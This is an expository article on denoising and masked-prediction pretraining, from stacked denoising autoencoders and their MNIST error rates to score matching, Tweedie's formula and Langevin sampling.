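# Denoising and masked prediction as pretraining objectives in language and vision

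## What it means to train a model by having it repair damaged data

Denoising and masked prediction are ways of training a neural network on unlabelled data. A program takes an example, such as a sentence or a photograph, damages a copy of it, and trains the network to restore the original from the copy. In denoising, the damage is typically random noise added to all the numbers that make up the example. In masked prediction, the program hides some of the words, or some regions of the picture, and the network fills them in. Researchers use both methods mostly for pretraining, a general first stage that comes before training for any particular task. In *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, Cai and Shi (2026) describe the language model BERT, the masked autoencoders of computer vision and a recent class of text generators as models that infer missing variables from visible context.

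A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training requires a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, and an algorithm that changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss. In supervised learning, people supply the desired outputs by hand, for instance by labelling thousands of reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Self-supervised learning doesn't need these labels because, as Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, the desired outputs come from the data themselves. For example, if a word is hidden from the network, the desired output is that word.

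### The parts of the model and how people reuse them

The network usually has two parts. An encoder turns the input into a representation, which is a vector (a list of numbers) or a series of vectors, and a decoder turns the representation into the output. Many applications need only the representation, so the decoder is discarded after pretraining. For example, to sort comments into positive, negative and neutral, a travel website's engineers can put a small classifier on top of the pretrained encoder and train it on a modest number of labelled comments. Fine-tuning also adjusts the encoder's weights during this training, while a linear probe freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum of the representation's entries per class. Fine-tuning can work well where a linear probe does badly, because the representation may hold useful information in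 a form that no weighted sum can extract.

Text and images both enter the network as a sequence of units. In text, each unit is a token (a word or a piece of a word), and in images it is often a patch (a small square of pixels). For example, *Context Autoencoder for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) cuts each image into a 14 by 14 grid and hides 98 of the 196 patches.

Most current networks of this kind are transformers, in which the units exchange information through attention. Attention updates each unit's vector using a weighted average of other units' vectors. In an autoregressive model, which predicts each token from the tokens before it, a fixed rule gives all later positions a weight of zero, whereas a bidirectional encoder has no such rule. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, contrast the two as predicting the next word and guessing a masked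 word from the words on both sides; the second is called masked language modelling. For example, in "The cat sat on the ___ until the fire brigade brought a ladder", the words before the blank suggest a mat or a sofa, and only the words after it point to a roof.

An autoregressive model can learn from predicting every token of an ordinary sentence because it sees only the tokens before the one it is predicting. When a model attends to both sides, the answer is already in its input, and as Xiao and Zhu note, predicting a token that the model has already received is trivial. Something must therefore be missing from the input for the model to learn from the task.

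### The copying problem

The same difficulty appeared earlier, in a more general form, with the autoencoder, a network trained to output its own input. Its training minimises the average of loss(x, f(x)), where f is the encoder followed by the decoder. The function f(x) = x brings this loss to zero. For example, if the encoder multiplies the input by an invertible matrix W and the decoder multiplies the result by the inverse of W, the network reconstructs every possible input perfectly, including inputs that look nothing like the data. Perfect reconstruction is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything about the data. In *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010) pointed out that a copy retains all the information in the input, so requiring a representation to retain information does not by itself ensure that the representation is useful.

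Two older remedies restrict the representation. One is a bottleneck, which gives the representation fewer entries than the input. A linear autoencoder with a bottleneck and a squared-error loss finds the same subspace as principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. The other remedy forces most entries of the representation to be zero.

Corrupting the input changes the task without constraining the representation. If a pixel has brightness 0.8 and the damaged copy has 0 in its place, a network that copies its input outputs 0, for a squared error of 0.64. To do better, it has to use the surrounding pixels. *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2008) tested this as a way to pretrain deep networks. Because copying the input no longer solves the task, the paper dropped the requirement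 that the representation be smaller than the input.

The network can still get by with copying if the input is redundant. In their 2010 paper, Vincent and colleagues considered inputs whose components come in identical pairs. If the corruption hides one component at a time, the network can restore it from its duplicate and does not have to learn any other dependency. Hiding a larger share of the components makes it more likely that the duplicate is hidden too.

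### The objective and its best possible answer

In general form, training searches for the function f that minimises

E[ loss(x, f(x̃)) ], with x̃ drawn from q(x̃|x).

Here x is a clean example, x̃ is a damaged copy of it, and the corruption q(x̃|x) is the random process that produces x̃ from x. E denotes the average over examples and random damage. Each training step picks an example, damages a copy, runs the network on that copy, compares the output with the original, and adjusts the weights slightly. When an example comes up again, the program damages it afresh. A network that learns to output the clean example this way is a denoising autoencoder. After pretraining, the encoder normally receives undamaged inputs.

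Many originals can produce the same damaged copy, so even an ideal model f makes errors. The loss determines which output is ideal.

Under squared error it is the conditional mean. Fix a damaged copy x̃ and let m = E[x | x̃] be the average of all the originals that could have produced it, each weighted by its probability. For any output a,

E[ ‖x − a‖² | x̃ ] = E[ ‖x − m‖² | x̃ ] + ‖m − a‖².

The cross term is absent because x − m averages to zero. The first term on the right does not depend on a, so the best output is a = m, and the first term is the error that remains.

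This mean may not resemble any real example. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) gives a case with two equally likely data points, −1 and +1, and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of standard deviation t. The optimal output is tanh(x̃/t²). With t = 0.5 and x̃ = 0.5, this is 0.96, close to a real data point. At x̃ = 0 the output is 0, which is not a data point. The same averaging blurs images. When several textures would fit a gap equally well, their mean is a smooth patch that matches none of them. For Gaussian noise, the step from x̃ to m also points towards regions where noisy data are more probable, which connects denoising with estimating probability densities.

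Averaging makes little sense for words, so a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a single blank equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. Write p_k for the true probability of token k given the damaged text, and r_k for the model's. The expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p_k log r_k = −Σ p_k log p_k + Σ p_k log(p_k / r_k).

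The first term on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when r equals p. The best possible model therefore outputs the conditional distribution of the hidden token.

If the word missing from "The cat sat on the ___" is "mat" in 6 of every 10 occurrences of this damaged sentence, "sofa" in 3 and "roof" in 1, the optimal model outputs probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its expected loss is 0.6 × ln(1/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(1/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(1/0.1) = 0.3065 + 0.3612 + 0.2303, or 0.898 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is the lowest any model can achieve. A model that outputs 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has an expected loss of 1.055, and the excess of 0.157 is the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. A model that puts all its probability on "mat"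 is right 60% of the time, as often as any model can be, but its expected loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to words that do occur.

Squared error also leads to the conditional distribution if each word is encoded as a vector with a 1 in that word's place and 0 elsewhere, as in *Masked prediction tasks* (2022). The conditional mean of these vectors, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), is the conditional distribution. In *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models*, Bengio, Yao and colleagues (2013) showed that a logarithmic loss trains the network to estimate the probability of the original given the damaged copy under any corruption process, not just masking. They also proved that a program can generate new data by repeatedly damaging an example and sampling a repair. Under suitable conditions and with enough training data, the long-run distribution of the samples converges to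 that of the data.

Masked language models are usually trained to predict each hidden token separately, so a model can minimize its training loss and still fill several blanks inconsistently. Suppose "She flew to ___ ___" ends in "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. The optimal model learns a separate distribution for each blank, giving "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each in the first, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. Drawing both words independently then produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time.

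The loss depends only on a network's outputs, so two networks with identical outputs have identical losses, however different their internal representations. The case for pretraining therefore rests on a further expectation about what the network must learn. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) states that a learner must capture the structure of the input distribution to undo the damage optimally. That is plausible, but researchers still have to test whether the network represents this structure in a form that later tasks can use, so they run fine-tuning and linear-probe tests instead of reporting only the pretraining loss.

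### Four choices

*Masked Modeling for Self-supervised Representation Learning on Vision and Beyond* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods by masking strategy, recovery target and network architecture, among other things. Architecture aside, four choices define an objective of this kind: the type of corruption, the amount of corruption, the recovery target, and the positions on which the loss is computed.

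Vincent and colleagues (2010) corrupted inputs with Gaussian noise, masking (setting a random share of the inputs to zero) and salt-and-pepper noise (setting a random share to the minimum or maximum value). With text, a program can also delete tokens, replace a run of them with a single blank, or shuffle the sentences. A blank marks where the damage is, but after a deletion the network also has to work out where something is missing. Xiao and Zhu describe next-token prediction as the special case of masking in which the mask covers everything to the right of the current position.

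In masking, the amount of corruption is the masking ratio, the share of the input that is hidden. With no corruption, the network only has to copy its input. With corruption so strong that x̃ carries no trace of x, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the network has to model the entire data distribution directly, so training on damaged copies has no advantage. Between these extremes, light damage leaves only a few plausible originals and so an easier distribution to learn, but the task can also be too easy. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2021) notes that in speech, masking too much makes the missing words impossible to infer, while masking too little removes the need for a rich model.

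Cai and Shi found a subtler problem with hiding only a small part of the data. Imagine a corpus that is half computer code and half prose, and a model that has learned each kind perfectly but gives code an overall weight of 0.9. If nothing is visible, the excess loss from this mistake is 0.51 nats by their formula. If the visible part already makes it 99.9% certain that the text is code, the excess shrinks to about 0.0013 nats, and training has almost no signal to correct the error. They proved that under schedules which always leave a large context visible, such errors can persist while the excess loss becomes exponentially small, provided that large contexts identify the kind of text. Their experiments use only artificial distributions that differ in nothing but these weights, so it remains unclear how much the effect matters for large trained models.

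A model can be trained to predict the original content, such as pixels or tokens, or a latent target made of features that a network computes. In *data2vec* (2022), the model receives a masked input and predicts its own features of the unmasked input. With squared error, the best prediction is still a conditional mean, now of features, so the model is no longer penalised for missing detail that the features omit. Latent targets carry the risk of a new trivial solution, in which the features become the same constant for every input and the model predicts them perfectly without learning anything useful. *data2vec* normalises its targets to help prevent this.

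When the corruption leaves part of the input intact, the loss can cover the whole output or only the damaged places. Vincent and colleagues weighted errors on damaged components by α and errors on untouched ones by β. With any β above zero, the network uses some of its capacity to reproduce what it has already received. Setting β to zero avoids that, and masked language models generally do so, but then each example provides less training signal. If the program hides 15 tokens out of 100, only those 15 contribute to the loss, while an autoregressive model gets a training signal from nearly every token in the same text.

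## The first denoising autoencoders

Until 2006, researchers had little success in training fully connected networks (in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next) with more than one or two hidden layers. Gradient descent from random initial weights tended to end in poor solutions. Then Geoffrey Hinton and others got much better results by first training the layers one at a time without labels, each on the output of the layer below, and then using the resulting weights as the starting point for supervised training. In Hinton's version, each layer was trained as a restricted Boltzmann machine, a probabilistic model that connects the input units to a layer of binary hidden units, with no connections inside either layer. A stack of these machines forms a deep belief network.

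Stacking ordinary autoencoders in the same way gave slightly worse classifiers, although their encoders compute the same kind of function as a Boltzmann machine. Vincent and colleagues wanted to close this gap by changing the autoencoder's training task.

### Training one layer, then the next

Each of their denoising autoencoders had a single hidden layer. Take an image x whose pixels have brightness between 0 and 1, and a damaged copy x̃. The encoder computes y = s(Wx̃ + b) and the decoder computes z = s(W′y + b′). Here W and W′ are matrices of weights, b and b′ are vectors of offsets, and s(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) squeezes each entry into the range from 0 to 1. The loss compares z with the clean image:

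L(x, z) = −Σ_j [ x_j log z_j + (1 − x_j) log(1 − z_j) ].

If pixel j lies on a pen stroke (x_j = 1) and the corruption sets it to 0, an output of 0.9 gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.105 nats, while an output of 0.1, close to the damaged value, gives 2.303. As with squared error, the best output for each pixel is the mean of its original value given the damaged image. For audio features, which have no fixed range, the first layer used a linear decoder and squared-error loss.

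Most of the experiments used masking noise, which sets some inputs to zero. The background of a plain digit image is also zero, so the input doesn't show which pixels were masked, and masking a background pixel changes nothing. Salt-and-pepper noise can add false ink as well as remove real ink, and Gaussian noise shifts every entry. None of the three depends on how pixels are arranged in the image. Vincent and colleagues left out spatial information on purpose because they wanted to apply the same corruption to hidden layers, whose entries have no known spatial arrangement.

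After training the first layer, Vincent and colleagues discarded its decoder and ran the undamaged images through its encoder. They corrupted the resulting representations, for example by setting a quarter of the entries to zero, and trained a second denoising autoencoder to restore the clean representations rather than the images. Once they had trained three layers, they put a classifier on top and fine-tuned all the weights on labelled, undamaged images.

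"Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders" (2008) justifies denoising with an argument from information theory. The mutual information between the clean input X and the representation Y is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of the data and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Training cannot change H(X). For any decoder that assigns probabilities p(X|Y), the average of log p(X|Y) is at most −H(X|Y), so reducing the reconstruction loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information. The same bound holds for an ordinary autoencoder, which can maximise it by copying its input. A denoising autoencoder computes Y from only the damaged copy of X, but the bound does not show that the resulting features are better for classification.

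### Error rates

The main tests used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and harder variants of it. Some variants rotated the digits, and others placed them on a background of random pixels or pieces of photographs. In other tasks, the networks classified rectangles as tall or wide, or shapes as convex or not. Full MNIST had 50,000 training images, the convexity task had 6,000, and each of the others had 10,000. Every task except full MNIST had 50,000 test images. The table gives the test errors, in per cent, that Vincent and colleagues reported in 2010 for networks with three hidden layers.

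| Task | Ordinary autoencoders | Deep belief network | Denoising autoencoders | Share of entries set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MNIST | 1.40 | 1.24 | 1.28 | 25% |
| Small MNIST subset | 3.46 | 3.11 | 2.84 | 10% |
| Rotated digits | 10.30 | 10.30 | 9.53 | 25% |
| Random-pixel background | 11.28 | 6.73 | 10.30 | 40% |
| Photographic background | 23.00 | 16.31 | 16.68 | 25% |
| Rotation and photographic background | 51.93 | 47.39 | 43.76 | 25% |
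| Rectangles | 2.41 | 2.60 | 1.99 | 10% |
| Rectangles with photographs | 24.05 | 22.50 | 21.59 | 25% |
| Convex shapes | 18.41 | 18.63 | 19.06 | 10% |

These figures have 95% confidence intervals of ±0.12 to ±0.44 points. Denoising autoencoders clearly beat ordinary ones on seven of the nine tasks; on the other two, full MNIST and convex shapes, the intervals overlap. They clearly beat deep belief networks on four tasks and clearly lost on one, the random-pixel background. Vincent and colleagues attributed that loss to the fact that restricted Boltzmann machines assume exactly this kind of noise, independent in each pixel, so their hidden units can ignore it. On a tenth task, recognising the genre of short music clips, the intervals were too wide to separate the methods.

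Some of the smaller differences depended on the search for good settings. In 2008, Vincent and colleagues set 10% of the input entries to zero and reported a 10.29% error rate for denoising on rotated digits, no better than ordinary autoencoders. A later search selected 25% and produced the 9.53% in the table. *Comparison of Training Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) repeated the comparison on MNIST with a general-purpose software toolbox. Its error rates were higher throughout, but denoising autoencoders (1.94%) again did better than ordinary autoencoders (2.54%), and this time they also beat the deep belief network (2.44%).

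Pretraining and fine-tuning used the same training images, so the gains did not come from extra data. In a finer search on rotated digits with photographic backgrounds, a wide range of noise levels worked better than zero noise, whether the network had one, two or three hidden layers. Without pretraining, the network with three hidden layers had an error above 89% on this task, where guessing among ten digits gives about 90%.

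Vincent and colleagues also trained ordinary autoencoders and a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, on noisy images to check whether the noise alone would help. The noise sometimes reduced the error slightly and sometimes increased it, and it helped clearly less than denoising did. The benefit of denoising therefore came from the clean target as well as from the greater variety of inputs.

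Gaussian noise lowered the error on rotated digits to 8.86%, but on random-pixel backgrounds the error was 11.73%, no better than with ordinary autoencoders. Salt-and-pepper noise, combined with a larger weight on errors at the damaged pixels, gave the lowest error of the denoising variants on all three tasks in this comparison. Its error on random-pixel backgrounds was 8.52%, still much higher than the deep belief network's.

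In another experiment, Vincent and colleagues froze the pretrained layers and trained support vector machines on their representations. With a linear support vector machine, which amounts to a linear probe, the error on rotated digits was 43.47% from the raw pixels, 21.74% from the first layer, 15.15% from the second and 10.00% from the third, close to the fine-tuned network's 9.53%. When they used random weights instead, the error rose with each layer, so the improvement came from what the layers had learned. Labels still had some influence, because the experiment used the networks that had performed best after fine-tuning.

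### What the first layer learned

Each hidden unit in the first layer has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be displayed as a small image, called a filter. A unit responds most strongly to inputs that resemble its filter. Vincent and colleagues trained autoencoders on 12-by-12-pixel patches from photographs of natural scenes and compared the filters by eye. An ordinary autoencoder with 50 hidden units learned small blobs. With 200 units, more than the 144 pixels in a patch, its filters looked random.

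They then added weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and tried ten strengths from 0.0001 to 1. None produced anything more structured than blobs. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and no weight decay produced edge detectors, each tuned to a light-dark boundary at a particular place and angle. These resemble the filters that sparse coding learns and the response patterns of simple cells in the visual cortex. Salt-and-pepper noise also gave edge detectors, while masking noise gave a mixture of edges and striped gratings.

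Theory had linked noise with weight decay, so the contrast was informative. Suppose the whole network computes a single linear map A, and the noise ε is Gaussian with variance σ² in each entry. Averaged over the noise, the squared error is

E‖x − A(x + ε)‖² = ‖x − Ax‖² + σ²‖A‖²,

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. In this case, training on noisy inputs is the same as weight decay on A. For nonlinear networks the penalty takes a more complicated form, and the equivalence holds only for very small noise. The edge detectors appeared at a noise level well outside that limit.

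When the network was trained on uncorrupted images of handwritten digits, most of its filters looked random. As the share of hidden pixels rose to 25% and then 50%, more filters resembled pen strokes and parts of digits such as loops. A single missing pixel can usually be inferred from its neighbours, but when half the pixels are missing, the network has to combine evidence from a larger area. These comparisons cover only the first layer and were made by eye, so the error rates are stronger evidence that denoising improved the representation.

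### The manifold picture

Vincent and colleagues also offered a geometric explanation. An image of 784 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and nearly all of the points in that space look like static. Images of a handwritten 7 differ in comparatively few ways, such as slant and stroke thickness, so they should lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called a manifold. Random damage usually moves an image off this surface. To restore the image, the network has to move it back, with a larger step when it is farther away. The representation can then serve as coordinates on the surface.

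A sampling experiment in the 2010 paper is consistent with this interpretation. Vincent and colleagues encoded a training digit up to the top layer and generated new images from that code, layer by layer. Ordinary autoencoders produced visibly degraded digits, while the denoising network produced clean ones and restored the missing hole in a 6 whose loop was filled in. It also sometimes opened a loop of an 8, making it look like a 3, so a sample could be a plausible digit but no longer belong to the original class.

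This picture remains an interpretation, because it assumes that the data lie near a manifold and neither paper measured how far the network's outputs were from one. Under squared error, even an ideal network outputs the mean of the possible originals, which lies slightly off a curved surface. If the data lie on a circle, for example, the mean of several points along an arc falls inside the circle. The network also cannot undo damage that turns one plausible digit into another, since the result is already on the surface. In 2011, Vincent made part of the picture exact by connecting Gaussian denoising with estimating the score, the gradient of the log-density.

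### Earlier denoising networks

The idea of training a network to remove noise was two decades old by then. Vincent and colleagues credited Yann LeCun's 1987 doctoral thesis and a paper he wrote that year with Patrick Gallinari and two others. These researchers flipped random bits in binary patterns and trained networks to restore the originals. They wanted an associative memory, a system that recalls a stored pattern from a damaged version, and LeCun measured how many patterns such a network could recall.

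Seung's 1998 paper *Learning Continuous Attractors in Recurrent Networks* came closer to the later work. It identified the copying problem, in which a network learns only to reproduce its input, and proposed training the network to fill in missing pixels as the remedy. Seung took 16 by 16 pixel images of digits, set a randomly placed 9 by 9 square to zero, almost a third of the image, and trained a recurrent network to restore it. Each hidden unit received input from a region of only 5 by 5 pixels, so some units received only missing pixels. The network passed its output back through the same layers, and the second pass improved the restoration.

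Seung also thought in terms of a manifold, consisting of states that the network leaves almost unchanged. He tested for it by approximating the trained network with a linear map near one such state. Many eigenvalues were close to one, so small displacements in the corresponding directions barely grew or shrank, as expected along a surface of stable states. This evidence was more direct than what the later papers offered, but it came from a network trained on a single class of digit.

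Vincent and colleagues' contribution was to use denoising to pretrain a deep classifier, with each layer learning to reconstruct the representation below it from a corrupted copy. At about the same time, Jain and Seung independently built a deep denoising network. Their goal was image restoration itself, so they trained every layer to bring the output closer to the original image.

### Why the stacking stopped

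Layer-by-layer pretraining got around the difficulty of training deep networks. Better training methods later removed much of that difficulty, so fully connected deep networks no longer needed the layer-by-layer stage. *Representation Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, names three of these methods: rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged; dropout, which switches off random units during training; and batch normalisation, which rescales the activations within a layer.

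The procedure also had drawbacks. The lower layers were trained first, so they could not adapt to the upper ones until fine-tuning. Engineers also had to choose settings for two phases, often without knowing how the first would affect the second. The chapter cites a study of chemical activity prediction in which pretraining helped considerably on many tasks but was slightly harmful on average. An earlier draft of *Representation Learning* noted that the original successes involved small datasets such as MNIST.

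These objections don't apply to denoising itself, because a program can corrupt the input once and train all the layers together to restore it. *Gradual training of deep denoising auto encoders* (2014) describes this joint training as a common final stage after stacking. In 2015, *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* dropped the separate pretraining phase and trained a network to denoise and classify at the same time. The network set a record on the version of MNIST in which the model is not allowed to use the spatial arrangement of the pixels.

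Separate pretraining survived mainly in language processing. In a passage quoted by Machine Learning Mastery, the textbook explains that a model can be pretrained once on a huge unlabelled collection of text. *Representation Learning* adds that words in particular can benefit because, when each word is represented by a vector with a single 1, any two different words are equally far apart. The input therefore doesn't show that "cat" is closer in meaning to "dog" than to "Tuesday". Pixel values already carry some information about similarity, so pretraining has less to add for images.

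## Gaussian denoising as a way to learn the score and energy of data

In the manifold picture, a denoising network moves a damaged image back towards the places where real images lie. When the noise is Gaussian and the loss is squared error, the best possible network moves each noisy input exactly in the direction in which the log-density of noisy data rises fastest, by a distance proportional to the slope. A program can therefore generate new data using a network that has only learned to remove noise. Diffusion models, the basis of many current image generators, depend on this.

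### Score, energy and the normalising constant

A probability density p(x) measures the probability per unit of volume near the point x. Its score is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇log p(x), a vector that points towards more probable data. For a bell curve with mean μ and variance s², the score is (μ − x)/s², which points to the mean and grows with the distance from it.

An energy function describes the same density with a single number for each x, which is low where data are probable:

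p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx.

The normalising constant Z makes the total probability equal to 1. Any network with one output can serve as E, provided Z is finite. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit such a model, minimises the average of −log p(x) = E(x) + log Z over the data. Without log Z, the network could reduce the loss by giving every input a low energy. But Z is a sum or integral over all possible inputs. Even if each of the 784 pixels in a digit image could only be black or white, Z would be a sum over 2^784 (about 10^236) images. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, noted that researchers usually used very slow random sampling or approximations that could be poor.

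The constant drops out of the score. Since Z does not depend on x, its gradient is zero and ∇log p(x) = −∇E(x). Hyvärinen therefore proposed score matching, which fits the model's score ψ(x) = −∇E(x) to the score of the data by minimising

J = ½ E[ ‖ψ(x) − ∇log p(x)‖² ], with x drawn from the data density p.

This explicit form contains the score of the data, which nobody knows. Hyvärinen removed it by expanding the square. The only term that involves both scores is −E[ψ · ∇log p]. For each coordinate i, p times the derivative of log p is the derivative of p itself, so integration by parts gives

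−∫ ψ_i ∂_i p dx = ∫ p ∂_i ψ_i dx,

provided that pψ vanishes far from the data. The result is implicit score matching:

J = E[ Σ_i ( ∂_i ψ_i(x) + ½ ψ_i(x)² ) ] + a constant that does not depend on the model.

Everything inside the average can now be computed from the model and the training examples. For a one-dimensional Gaussian model with ψ(x) = −m(x − μ), where μ is the mean of the data and s² is their variance, the objective is −m + ½m²s². Its minimum is at m = 1/s², the same estimate that maximum likelihood gives. Hyvärinen proved that score matching and maximum likelihood also agree for Gaussians in several dimensions. In simulations with four-dimensional, non-Gaussian data, score matching had slightly larger errors than maximum likelihood when the model had the right form, and slightly smaller errors when it did not.

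With a large neural network, calculating ∂_i ψ_i for every coordinate takes a lot of computation. For this reason, Song and Ermon (2019) considered the method unscalable to deep networks and high-dimensional data in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*. A large, flexible network can also overfit a finite training set. If its score near each training example x_i is −m(x − x_i), the objective equals −m, so training can lower it without limit by increasing m. As m grows, the corresponding density becomes a set of ever narrower spikes on the training examples.

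### From score matching to denoising

In 2011, Vincent showed that training on noisy data avoids the expensive derivatives. Let x̃ = x + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every coordinate. The noisy data have their own density, a smoothed version of p:

q_σ(x̃) = ∫ p(x) q(x̃|x) dx.

The score of q_σ is as unknown as that of p. However, the corruption q(x̃|x) is a bell curve around a known x, and its score is (x − x̃)/σ². This vector points from the noisy copy back to the original. Denoising score matching trains ψ to predict it:

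minimise E[ ‖ψ(x̃) − (x − x̃)/σ²‖² ].

To see why this works, compare the loss with the one that would be ideal, E[ ‖ψ(x̃) − ∇log q_σ(x̃)‖² ]. When both squares are expanded, the terms ‖ψ(x̃)‖² are identical, and the terms without ψ do not affect training. Only the cross terms remain to be compared. Apart from a common factor of −2, the cross term of the ideal loss is

E[ ψ(x̃) · ∇log q_σ(x̃) ]
= ∫ ψ(x̃) · ∇q_σ(x̃) dx̃
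= ∫∫ ψ(x̃) · p(x) ∇q(x̃|x) dx dx̃
= ∫∫ p(x) q(x̃|x) ψ(x̃) · (x − x̃)/σ² dx dx̃
= E[ ψ(x̃) · (x − x̃)/σ² ].

The second line uses q_σ ∇log q_σ = ∇q_σ, the third moves the gradient inside the integral that defines q_σ, and the fourth uses the same identity for q(x̃|x). The last line is the cross term of the denoising loss. The two losses therefore differ by a constant and are both minimized by the score of the noisy data.

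Defining the network's output as r(x̃) = x̃ + σ²ψ(x̃) turns this into an ordinary denoising autoencoder. The loss becomes E[ ‖r(x̃) − x‖² ]/σ⁴, the usual reconstruction error divided by a constant.

Vincent also found an energy function for which the equivalence holds exactly with a simple autoencoder. It has one hidden layer, a linear output, and tied weights, meaning that the decoder reuses the encoder's weight matrix in transposed form:

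r(x) = Wᵀ s(Wx + b) + c, with s(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)).

The corresponding energy is

E(x) = (1/σ²) [ ½‖x‖² − c · x − Σ_j log(1 + exp(W_j · x + b_j)) ],

where W_j is row j of W. The derivative of log(1 + e^a) is s(a), so −∇E(x) = (r(x) − x)/σ². Training this autoencoder to remove Gaussian noise thus fits the density exp(−E)/Z to the smoothed data by score matching. With σ = 1, the formula is also the energy of a restricted Boltzmann machine with Gaussian inputs, up to a constant, once its hidden units have been summed out. The two rival building blocks of early deep networks can therefore describe the same family of densities and differ in how they are trained. The result does not cover the masking noise and cross-entropy loss behind most of the 2008 and 2010 error rates.

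### Tweedie's formula and a two-point example

The same fact has a shorter derivation that doesn't mention energies or score matching. Differentiating the smoothed density gives

∇q_σ(x̃) = ∫ p(x) q(x̃|x) (x − x̃)/σ² dx.

Dividing by q_σ(x̃) turns p(x) q(x̃|x) into the probability of each original given the noisy copy, so the right-hand side becomes an average over possible originals:

∇log q_σ(x̃) = ( E[x | x̃] − x̃ ) / σ².

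Tweedie's formula relates the mean E[x | x̃] to the score. This mean is the best possible output under squared error, so any network that denoises optimally also gives the score, whatever its architecture.

In the earlier example, the two data points, +1 and −1, are equally likely. If the noisy observation is 0.5 and σ = 1, the odds that the original was +1 are e to 1, a probability of 0.731. The denoised value is 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462, and the score is (0.462 − 0.5)/1 = −0.038. For the same observation with σ = 0.5, the odds are e⁴ to 1, the denoised value is 0.964, and the score is (0.964 − 0.5)/0.25, or about +1.86.

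The sign changes because the two scores belong to different densities. At σ = 1, the two bell curves around −1 and +1 merge into a single hump centred on zero, so the density at 0.5 rises towards zero. At σ = 0.5, they form separate peaks, and the density at 0.5 rises towards +1. The clean data have no ordinary density because all the probability sits on two points. As σ shrinks, the score at 0.5 grows without limit, reaching about 8 at σ = 0.25. A denoising network trained at one noise level therefore learns only the score of the data smoothed at that level.

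### Small noise and contractive autoencoders

If the clean data do have a smooth density, light noise barely changes its score. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, studied this limit. For a network that reproduces clean inputs closely, a Taylor expansion of the denoising loss gives approximately

E[ ‖x − r(x)‖² ] + σ² E[ ‖∂r/∂x‖² ],

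where ‖∂r/∂x‖² is the sum of the squared derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs. For a linear network, this is the familiar weight-decay penalty.

The second term penalises sensitivity to the input. Contractive autoencoders, which other researchers introduced in 2011, contain a similar penalty, but on the encoder alone. Reconstruction error pulls the other way, because the network must still distinguish one training example from another. The compromise is to remain sensitive in directions in which the data vary and to ignore the rest. Alain and Bengio proved that, as σ approaches zero, the best function for this penalised loss is

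r(x) = x + σ² ∇log p(x) + terms that shrink faster than σ².

The proof assumes a density that is positive everywhere, unlimited data and a network that can represent any smooth function. It does not require r to come from an energy function. For a Gaussian density with mean 0 and variance 1, the best denoiser is x̃/(1 + σ²), which implies a score of −x̃/(1 + σ²), while the true score of the clean data is −x̃. The implied score is about 1% too small at σ = 0.1 and half the true value at σ = 1.

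The theorem also changed how researchers interpreted reconstruction error. Earlier work had treated it as an energy, with a small error indicating probable data. But r(x) − x is proportional to the score, which is zero at local minima of the density as well as at its peaks. In the two-point example with σ = 0.5, a network given x̃ = 0 outputs exactly 0, although 0 is the least probable value between the peaks. Alain and Bengio saw the same effect when they trained a network on points along a spiral in the plane. Its corrections pointed towards the nearest arm and shrank to almost zero halfway between two arms. They ran the training several times and showed the two best-looking results, so the figure illustrates the theorem but does not test its reliability.

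### Generating data by repeated corruption

The 2013 sampling chain of Bengio and colleagues, as summarised in *Comprehensive Exploration of Synthetic Data Generation* (2024), alternates between drawing a damaged copy X̃ of the current example X and drawing a new X from the network's estimate of p(x|x̃). The data distribution is stable under this procedure because, if X already follows it, the original X given X̃ is distributed as p(x|x̃), so a fresh draw from p(x|x̃) has the same distribution as the X it replaces. According to *GSNs* (2015), which builds on this work, the method is attractive because it turns the difficult problem of modelling a distribution into supervised learning, with damaged inputs and clean targets.

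The chain explores the data faster when the noise is heavier. With data at +1 and −1 and a perfect denoiser, it switches from one value to the other in about 22% of rounds at σ = 1, 3.4% at σ = 0.5, and 0.005% at σ = 0.25. But heavier noise also leaves more possible originals for the network to model. A network trained with squared error outputs only the mean of these originals, which is an adequate guide when the noise is light and all plausible originals lie close together.

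Langevin dynamics, an alternative procedure, needs nothing except the score. It repeats the update

x ← x + (η/2) ∇log p(x) + √η z,

where η is a small step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1. The score pushes x towards probable data, and the noise keeps it from settling on a single peak. Over many small steps, the distribution of x approaches p.

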